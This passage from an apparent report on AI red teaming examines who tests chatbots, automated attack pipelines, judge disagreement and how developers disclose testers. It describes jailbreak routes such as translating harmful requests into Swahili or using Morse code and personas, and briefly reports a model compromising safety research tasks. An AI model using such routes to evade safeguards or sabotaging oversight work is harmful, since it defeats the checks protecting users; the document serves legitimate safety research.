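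Evaluators told NPR that the lack of uniform rules leaves them in a weak position with the companies they assess. A developer could keep its pledge and still replace an evaluator after an unwelcome report. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term or letting an outside body choose them would make that harder. Either change would give the developer less control over who sees its unreleased models, which is probably the main reason a company would resist.

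## Whether automated testing removes the bias

Every remedy discussed so far involves choosing different people. Developers could instead use a program to write the attacks, hoping that testers' backgrounds would no longer limit the findings. A program can generate thousands of prompts overnight, and many language models can write at least some Swahili.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists three common arguments for automation: it saves time and money, it spares people from harmful material, and it lets developers test many systems in the same way. These are good reasons to automate, but they don't show that an automated test is less biased. Whether it is less biased depends on how many of the important choices people still make.

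### How a program red-teams a chatbot

Automated red teaming usually involves three programs. An attacking model generates prompts, the target (the chatbot under test) replies, and a judge classifies each reply as harmful or not. The attacking model often starts with seed prompts that people wrote, and uses the judge's classifications to select which variations to develop. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

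Someone has to choose the list of harms, the seeds, the attacking model's instructions and the judge before automated testing starts. Suppose the company with the English and Swahili chatbot gives an attacking model its existing plan, which covers data leaks, malware and hidden instructions. The model may write 100,000 prompts on those subjects overnight. Even if it can write Swahili, all the prompts may be in English because nobody told it to use both languages.

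A gap in the languages an automated tester uses is easier to fix than a lack of Swahili speakers on a human panel, because the company only has to change the tester's instructions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that writes attacks for any goal a user describes in ordinary language. Its developers did not explicitly train or test it in languages other than English. It still produced some attacks in other languages, because their seed material suggested switching languages to disguise an attack.

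### Searching more of the same list

The case for automation is strongest when the goal is clear. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed the attempts of 1,674 people at 30 security challenges, such as making a chatbot reveal protected information. People who automated at least part of their work solved about 70% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved just under half.

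Participants chose whether to automate, so some of the gap may come from better attackers being more likely to write programs. More than half of the cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated also included manual work. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were faster. The organisers set every goal in advance, so the results can't show whether automation finds dangers that nobody listed.

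Automation can also make a collection of prompts more varied. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to generate 27,650 new prompts from 1,000 prompts in the Adversarial Nibbler contest and seven strategies that its participants had used. This took about 12 hours, whereas collecting the originals had taken months. The new prompts named 535 places, compared with 58 in the originals.

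Much of that increase could come from size, since the new collection is almost 28 times as large. Quaye and colleagues also had the models write two collections of about 1,000 prompts, which allow a fairer comparison. The collection based only on the contest prompts named 186 places, and the one based only on the strategies named 130, still two to three times as many as people had named. However, one of the strategies was to replace one place with another, so the added variety came partly from the instructions.

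Naming a place is also much easier than knowing what would offend people there. A program can change "fishermen in Maine" to "fishermen in Accra", but the three image filters in this study looked mainly for sexual content, violence, hate and bias. They would be unlikely to flag a picture of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, which the students in Ghana objected to. Quaye and colleagues warn that the new prompts may "repeat or amplify existing biases" if the seeds lack variety, and note that many language models were trained mainly on English text. Some of the models refused to write variations on particularly sensitive prompts, so an attacking model's own safety training can leave gaps in a test.

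### Dangers missing from the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a program can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but can't detect what the list omits. The paper compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen and had been calibrated mostly on people with light skin. In 2020, researchers reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem.

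To look for a similar gap in AI testing, Gaikwad machine-translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English test set, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 in 375 attempts, including eight out of 75 in Swahili.

Taken alone, the Swahili result would be unlikely to arise by chance. If language made no difference, all eight failures would fall on the Swahili side only about once in 256 tries. But a program judged the answers and no native speaker checked them, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The experiment also can't separate the effect of language from errors by the translator or the judging program.

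This automated experiment took about two hours on a laptop and required no Swahili speaker, only someone who thought of adding Swahili. But because the requests were translated from an English list, they could not reveal a danger that exists only in Swahili, such as an ethnic insult with no English equivalent.

A developer might try to fill such gaps by asking a language model what is missing from the developer's list. The answer would probably include more languages, but it might not include the omens and taboos that students in Ghana and India reported. Gaikwad proposes a good test, which is to give an automated attacker an English-centred list and see whether it finds local harms as often as local people do. If it does, a central part of the paper's argument is wrong.

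The subjects of the tests can also come from outside the company. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) describes building prompts from real fact checks, so that the tests reflect false claims in different languages and places. This should broaden the list of subjects, but the list still depends on which claims fact-checkers have had the time and money to investigate.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

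Even with the same list of harms, the wording of the instructions can affect the results. Michael Feffer, who led the comparison of six published exercises described earlier, and other researchers examined instructions from 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their paper, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, identifies thirteen ways the instructions differ, including their length, how narrowly they define the risk, whether they give examples, what expertise they require and how long testers have. One exercise simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others supplied long lists of harms with criteria for each.

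The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five targets. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

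| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower description | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

For physical harm and autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. The rebound at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. But the researchers tested only one specific danger for each kind of harm, and for physical harm it was making the poison ricin. The low success rate there may reflect strong safeguards around ricin rather than a general effect of specific instructions.

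The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, and the researchers did not add or remove them at random. The texts also differed in other ways, so something else about the ones with examples may have made the attacks more successful. The finding that changing the instructions can change the results is better supported. The same patterns appeared when a more advanced model wrote the attacks.

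The researchers estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. The estimates are rough because they rest on only three kinds of harm and five targets. Still, a developer comparing two chatbots could get a misleading answer if one team had instructions about physical harm and the other had instructions about psychological harm.

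Some of the apparent effect of who the testers are may therefore come from the instructions organisers gave them. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON visitors, for example, had different backgrounds but also very different instructions. The study used no human testers and did not vary the attacker's expertise, so it can't show whether instructions or background matter more. People may also respond to instructions differently from a language model, which can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

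A developer could separate the effect of testers' backgrounds from the effect of their instructions by giving both security researchers and nurses an open brief and a specific one. If the nurses found different problems from the researchers under both briefs, their background would be a much better explanation than the instructions.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

An automated test also needs a definition of success, and researchers often take theirs from someone else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the program that judged the replies.

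To see whether this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same replies from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to one kind of attack by hand. The table shows the share of those attacks that each judge counted as successful.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
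| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier but less safe under OpenAI Moderation, a program that screens text for harmful content. The human labels show little difference between the two models. Only the gap for OpenAI Moderation remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements come from mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator considered unsuccessful attacks, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool receives only the reply, so it can misclassify a refusal that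 mentions a bomb as help with making one.

Even a single judge can produce different success rates, depending on which scores count as success. One program scored the replies from 1 to 5. If scores of 3 or higher count, 4.6% of the attacks succeeded, but if only a 5 counts, 1.3% did. The choice of judge matters most when the results are close. Under all eight judges, a second attack had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first. The instruction experiment found differences of only a few points and relied on one automated judge, so using another judge might have changed some of its results.

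The annotator's labels may also be wrong, because they come from one person and human annotators often disagree, as the experiments on harm ratings showed. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. If a developer picks the automated judge that best matches this annotator, the judge may repeat the annotator's blind spots thousands of times. The developers of the general-purpose attacking model would have preferred human judges for some of their tests, but recognising the harms in those tests required specialists. Automation therefore doesn't always remove the need for the right experts.

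### Simulated testers

If background affects what people try, a developer could ask an attacking model to adopt personas, or imitations of people with different backgrounds. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a political strategist and a historical revisionist to represent expert attackers, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor to represent ordinary users. The persona descriptions include details such as age, occupation and location, and those for ordinary users also include ethnicity, religion, politics and wealth. A model rewrites existing prompts from the persona's point of view.

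In that experiment, GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge, and all four personas increased the success rate. A larger experiment in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as attacker and judge but used six targets. The table gives averages over the six. A higher variety score means the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
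| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Experts invented by a program | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary users invented by a program | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The expert personas clearly helped attacks succeed, while the two handwritten personas of ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. The wording varied most when a program invented new personas for different prompts. But variety in wording is a poor measure of variety in risks, since a hundred differently worded prompts can all ask for the same dangerous information.

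These results don't show that a simulated background can replace a real one, because neither experiment compared the yoga instructor persona with actual yoga instructors. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas reflect much less knowledge and experience than real people have, and that some are stereotypes. One professional red teamer who tried their system said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like its members. Researchers wanted in-group testers because of this difference.

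A persona can draw out information that the attacking model has learned but would not otherwise use. For example, a persona of a nurse in Mombasa might prompt the model to use a Swahili insult, but only if the model has already learned that the word is an insult. Newer models probably contain more information than GPT-4o about Swahili and local customs, so their personas may be better, but this needs to be tested by comparing them with real people.

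Someone also has to decide which personas to include. When a program invents them, a language model scores how well each one suits the prompt, and the program keeps the better match. For a prompt about malware, it will probably choose a hacker and may never choose the nurse from Mombasa. OpenAI similarly chose experts for risks it had already identified. Deng and colleagues recommend checking who is missing from a collection of personas, and involving people with relevant lived experience when the stakes are high.

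Personas may be more useful as a tool for human testers. Eleven practitioners wrote their own personas and used the resulting prompts as a starting point. All found some of the prompts surprising. Those who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Editing may have helped, or people may have kept editing when they were already close to success. Everyone also used the personas last, after practising with two other methods, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts.

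### What automation leaves to people

Apart from speed, the strongest argument for automation is that red teaming can harm testers. Ahmad and colleagues say automation can reduce the time people spend on undesirable content and let them concentrate on the most valuable work. Personas might also help those who still write attacks. One practitioner said that writing as "I" felt too close, while writing about a character felt more like an experiment.

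But someone still has to check what the programs produce. The researchers who ran the instruction experiment read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their results. Zhang, Suh and colleagues write that when social media companies first tried to automate content moderation, moderators had to work faster without getting more support. Automated systems sometimes flagged harmless posts, including posts about LGBTQ+ issues, which gave moderators more to review. Red teaming may turn out better than content moderation did, but the comparison is a good reason to measure how much harmful material people still read after a developer automates its tests.

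Automation could also make selection bias worse by giving fewer people control over a test. A panel of 100 people can bring 100 sets of ideas, even if many overlap, whereas a few engineers can write the list, instructions and judging criteria for a million attacks. If none of the engineers thinks to include Swahili, the large number of attacks will lead readers to underestimate the chance that it was left out.

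Automated tests do, however, make some kinds of bias much easier to measure. A developer can rerun a program with a single change, but can't easily do the same with a panel, whose members remember the first exercise. For example, it could ask Swahili speakers to write 50 seed prompts, run the test with and without those prompts, and have the same speakers judge a mixture of replies from both runs. Any flaws found only with the added prompts would be ones the original seeds had missed.

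## How participation is documented and disclosed

A short list of flaws may mean that a chatbot is safe or that no competent tester examined it, and readers need to know something about the testers to tell which. Developers' disclosures about their testers have ranged from long lists of names to a single sentence of thanks.

### What a list of names reveals

OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name at the end of the GPT-4 system card. It had engaged more than 50 experts, so at least ten are missing. OpenAI did not explain why, though some may have asked to stay anonymous. The list doesn't include anyone's employer, field or country, or what they tested. Readers have to look elsewhere to learn, for example, that Roya Pakzad compared the model's answers in English and Farsi.

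OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) names 25 testers of a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. For GPT-4o, OpenAI named 97 people and three organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI). Because OpenAI published names and not just head counts, readers can compare the panels. Nine of the 25 GPT-4V testers reappear on the GPT-4o list, counting two listed under shorter first names, but only two of the 41 GPT-4 testers do. About 85 of the 97 were therefore new, so OpenAI did not keep drawing on the same small group. The newcomers could still share the earlier testers' blind spots if OpenAI recruited them in the same way.

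Reporting only the number of countries and languages better protects testers' privacy, but it can leave readers unsure which languages were included. The GPT-4o panel's 45 languages may or may not include Swahili. The GPT-4o system card gives much more detail about a separate project on five African languages, for which OpenAI credits ten people by name. On school science questions translated into Swahili, GPT-4o scored 86.5%, compared with 94.8% in English. Readers can therefore tell that somebody tested Swahili, and that those tests covered science and common misconceptions, so they would not have uncovered an ethnic insult.

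In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view. That is probably more useful than the list of 41 names to someone deciding, for example, whether to offer the chatbot in Kenya.

OpenAI also credited one person, the software engineer Shane Jones, with a specific finding. Jones, who is not on the list of testers, was the first to report publicly that GPT-4 sometimes allowed image requests in Morse code that it refused in English. If developers linked more findings to the people who made them, readers could see which kinds of testers catch which kinds of flaws.

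When an organisation does the testing, it can publish its own report, as Irregular did for GPT-6 Astra, and control which results readers see first. That control might have mattered for UK AISI, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its system card, but *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, says Anthropic gave it too little prominence, beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic might disagree, but it decides how prominent an outsider's finding is in its own card.

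### Taking part without endorsing

OpenAI introduces the list of testers in the GPT-4 system card with a disclaimer that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAIs policies". The lists for GPT-4V and GPT-4o have the same disclaimer.

Testers need the disclaimer because their names appear in a document that accompanies a product launch, although they did not decide whether to launch the product. The GPT-4 experts had also worked on early versions and precursors of the released model, so they could not vouch for the final one.

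Their opinions of OpenAI's work differed too. Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Financial Times that OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations examined how the model might help with a cyberattack on military systems and was surprised by how detailed its instructions were, but she and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during testing. Dan Hendrycks called for much more robust evaluations. All three are on the list of 41.

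The disclaimer is a warning not to assume that the 41 named experts all consider the model safe. Without it, people with doubts about the launch might refuse to be named or to take part at all, and the panel would lean towards people who were comfortable with OpenAI's plans.

The disclaimer covers only OpenAI's plans and policies, so readers can't tell from it whether the testers agree with OpenAI's account of what they found. A tester who rated a flaw "high" would still be listed even if OpenAI later described it as minor. OpenAI thanked 14 people for comments on drafts, but only one of them was also a named tester. Developers could help by stating whether testers had read the report before publication and by letting any who disagreed add a short comment.

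### Six questions about a red team

Feffer and colleagues turned their recommendations into a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The table applies the six questions about team composition to the GPT-4 card and to two current cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card.

The GPT-4 column covers OpenAI's description of its expert panel, the Claude column covers Anthropic's general statements about crowd workers and external testing, and the Astra column covers only OpenAI's account of Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. Both current cards discuss other outside testing elsewhere, so "unanswered" means unanswered in these passages, not in the whole card.

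| Question | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the criteria for including or excluding members, and why? | Answered: prior research or experience in risk areas, with reasons for choosing those areas | Partly: standards for the platforms that supply crowd workers, but none for individual testers | Partly: Gray Swan's speciality, but not why OpenAI chose the firm |
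| How diverse is the team on relevant demographic characteristics? | Partly: mostly highly educated or experienced in industry, with ties to English-speaking Western countries; no figures | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| How many members are internal and how many external? | Partly: more than 50 outsiders; no figure for staff | Partly: most evaluations ran in-house; no head count | Partly: one outside firm; no head count |
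| How is expertise distributed among members? | Partly: 13 fields; no numbers for each | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| What biases or blind spots might the team have? | Answered: a likely tilt towards risks that academics and AI firms already worry about | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| What incentives or disincentives do members have? | Unanswered | Partly: a commitment to fair pay for crowd workers; no rates | Unanswered |

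Some of these verdicts are debatable. A stricter reader might mark the first GPT-4 answer down because OpenAI did not explain whom it excluded. The comparison also favours GPT-4 because OpenAI was describing its whole expert panel in one place. Still, GPT-4's two full answers take up only a few sentences, so a card of nearly 200 pages had room for similar ones.

The GPT-4o card would do better on diversity and expertise, since it gives totals for countries and languages and lists the fields that testers reported. But its description of the panel has no admission about blind spots like the one from 2023. Together, the two cards would at least partly answer most of the questions.

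The Astra passage gives far more detail about results than about the people involved. OpenAI reports that in Gray Swan's test, averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better. But the 1,810 attacks came from contests, so they were selected twice, first when people decided whether to enter and again when somebody chose which of their attacks to keep. Readers would need a description of both steps to judge what the test might have missed.

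The incentives of expert testers seem to be the hardest detail to find out. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI says that its annotators receive a market wage and can opt out of unpleasant tasks, but it says nothing similar about its expert testers. The public learned from a newspaper what those experts were paid. Feffer and colleagues likewise found that organisers of the six exercises they studied usually disclosed the costs of crowdsourced teams but not those of expert teams.

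Anthropic reports that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, so even a complete description of the external testers would cover the smaller part of the testing. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most red teamers employed by companies had limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical subjects. If that is true of a particular developer, its staff's expertise should interest readers more than the names of its external testers.

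Organisers could also answer all six questions with vague phrases such as "a diverse group of experts". Feffer and colleagues did not set a standard for a good answer, and they proposed that future research evaluate and improve the questions. One simple standard would be that an answer should let a reader name a risk the team was unlikely to find. The GPT-4 card meets this standard. It says that the testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, so a reader can guess that they may have missed problems in Swahili.

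### What recent reviews measure

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises and found no standard procedures or requirements for reporting red teaming. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 suggest that documentation is still inconsistent, although they mostly cover which tests developers report, not who carried them out.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. They built a scoring system that gives safety evaluation and critical risks 45% of the total weight, and had several language models judge how complete each document is.

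Inconsistent labels make it harder to find out who tested a model. The table of contents in Anthropic's Opus 5 card has five headings on outside testing, between pages 11 and 103. Two concern UK AISI, one is "External Red Teaming", and another is "Additional external testing". A reader who stopped at the first would find a sentence thanking unnamed testers.

Another weakness of completeness scores is that a section on external testing could count as present whether it contains one sentence of thanks or a full description of the panel. An index would need separate indicators to measure disclosure of panel composition, and the six questions from Feffer and colleagues would be a reasonable start.

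*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) looks beyond developers' own documents to 248 sources published after models were released, such as websites and code repositories. It compares developers' reporting with third parties' and breaks the results down by region, sector and whether the model is open. This captures testing by people the developer never invited, which a system card usually can't. The paper also notes that system cards have become fairly standard but still differ in the evaluations they include. It cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators and also shows uneven reporting.

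Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they relied on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It considered this common across the industry and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors on some subjects.

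Expert red teaming is even harder to reproduce than a benchmark. Once testers have seen a model, they can't approach it afresh, and the early version they tested may no longer exist. A description of the panel is therefore often a reader's best evidence of what the exercise could have found.

### Panels that never reach the public

A full and accurate description of one panel could still mislead readers if the developer ran several and reported only one. This is an example of the file-drawer problem, in which researchers leave unwelcome results unpublished. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, asks developers how they deal with this problem. It also asks whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, who received the results at each stage, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

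In the earlier worked example, a panel of ten with two Swahili speakers had a 58% chance of finding the Swahili flaw. If a developer ran three such panels independently, there would be an 80% chance that at least one missed it. The developer could then publish only that panel's report, with an accurate description of a well-chosen team, and readers would have no reason to suspect the flaw.

These documents contain no evidence that any developer has done this on purpose. It could also happen innocently, if staff leave out an early exercise because they consider it out of date. A developer could state in one sentence how many panels tested the model and how many of their reports contributed to the card.

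### What laws and standards require

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading AI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This agreement does not establish who should serve on those teams, and the rules mostly leave that open too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It does not require them to describe the evaluators' qualifications, backgrounds or pay. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on California's approach.

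Developers in California may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. In their question bank, Feffer and colleagues similarly ask organisers to justify any details they withhold or delay. Panel organisers following such a rule would write "we have withheld the names of nine testers because they worked on unfixed security flaws" instead of publishing an incomplete list without explanation.

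The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further on qualifications. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers models that could pose risks on a very large scale, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications are a doctorate, experience designing a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. Developers should also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to a safer one or they searched early and still can't find anyone qualified.

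Signatories explain their choice of external evaluator in a report to the EU's AI Office. They also pass on any available reports by the evaluators, but doing so doesn't imply that they endorse the contents. OpenAI has the reverse disclaimer, that testers don't endorse the developer. The public may see only a summary of the signatories' report, so the regulator can learn more about the evaluators.

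These qualifications make sense for judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but they favour the highly educated people who already dominated the GPT-4 panel. The students in Ghana who knew about fishing taboos would not have matched any of the three examples. The code doesn't stop a developer from recruiting them, but it gives no particular reason to do so and has no provision for a demographic description of the team.

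The US guidance is the most direct about who should be on a red team. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise. It recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and discipline, and that understand the culture in which people will use the system. It also suggests checking that the people who run human-feedback exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model. However, the profile is voluntary, and a developer could follow all of it without publishing anything about its testers.

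Anthropic names California's law and the EU code among the rules covered by its compliance framework, so these texts influence how at least one leading developer works. The company also says it may skip some of its most demanding investigations for models that are not at the frontier. This can be a sensible use of limited expert time, but it means readers can't assume that the people who tested one model also tested the next.

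### Reasons to withhold names

A tester may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone whose job was to make a chatbot write racist abuse could face harassment if strangers found the transcripts and assumed she agreed with what the chatbot wrote. The participants in the Korean study had described painful experiences of prejudice, and naming them would have publicly linked them to the stereotype. A tester's employer might also object to her name appearing in another company's launch document.

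Security is a stronger reason to withhold the names of some testers than of others. Criminals or spies could target a person who has found an unfixed flaw in a popular browser or tested a model without its biological safeguards. They are unlikely to target a lawyer who checked whether a chatbot invented court cases.

The developer may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. If a company hired 30 musicians to test an unreleased model, a competitor could guess that it was about to launch a music product. This justifies secrecy before the launch but not afterwards. A company may also want to hide that its panel was small or cheap, which readers would need to know.

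Publishing panelists' names mainly helps outsiders check a developer's claims. They can confirm that the experts exist, look for financial ties to the company and see whether the same people keep returning. Names are much less useful for finding blind spots, because they don't show which languages people used or how long they spent on each subject. Totals can be better for that purpose if they describe the work as well as the people.

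Suppose the company with the English and Swahili chatbot eventually recruits a broader panel of 60 and publishes this table, whose numbers are invented.

| Language tested | Testers | Hours | Flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 1,140 | 85 |
| Swahili | 6 | 60 | 14 |

The table shows that testing in Swahili took 5% of the hours and accounted for 14% of the flaws. Testers found about three times as many flaws per hour in Swahili as in English, which suggests that more testing in Swahili would uncover more flaws. Readers would not have learned this if the company had published only that 60 people tested the chatbot in two languages. The six Swahili speakers remain anonymous.

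### Keeping totals anonymous

Readers can still identify people from totals when groups are small. If the company adds a table that divides the Swahili speakers by profession and only one of them is a doctor, her colleagues may recognise her. OpenAI ran a similar risk in the GPT-4o card, which describes an unnamed red teamer's findings on research-level quantum physics. A physicist reading the list of 97 names might well guess who the red teamer was.

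Leaving out small numbers doesn't always protect testers' anonymity. If a table shows 60 testers, of whom 40 work in security and 19 in law, and leaves the figure for medicine blank, anyone can work out that there was one doctor. The company could combine law and medicine into one group of 20, but then readers won't know whether any doctor took part, and they often most need to know about the smallest groups.

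A plain statement about coverage can fill some of these gaps. For example, the company could write that "at least one medically trained Swahili speaker tested medical advice in Swahili". This shows that the subject was not ignored, and it identifies nobody if the country has thousands of such people. Stating what nobody tested is even safer for testers' privacy, since it describes no one.

Readers would still have to trust the company's figures. One solution is to give the full list of names to an auditor or regulator, who checks the totals and any conflicts of interest and publishes only the result. *Evaluation Cards* suggests another, cryptographic commitments, for material that developers can't release. Before testing starts, the company would run the list through a program that turns it into a short code called a hash, and publish the code. Changing even one name would produce a different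 code, so an auditor could later confirm that the company had not altered the list after seeing the results. The company should add random text to the list first, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely names and test whether they produce the same code. A hash proves only that the list is unchanged, so someone still has to check that the original was accurate.

Developers can also name testers after a system card is published. OpenAI updated the Astra card several times in the month after its release, correcting health scores and adding appendices on newer products. It could name security testers who agree to it in a similar update, once companies have fixed the flaws the testers found.

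Testers could decide how much to reveal. On the GPT-4o list, one person appears with only an initial for a surname. But a voluntary list could make a panel look more academic than it was, because academics benefit from public credit, while someone who tested insults against her own group may prefer not to be named. The totals should therefore include everyone who took part, named or not.
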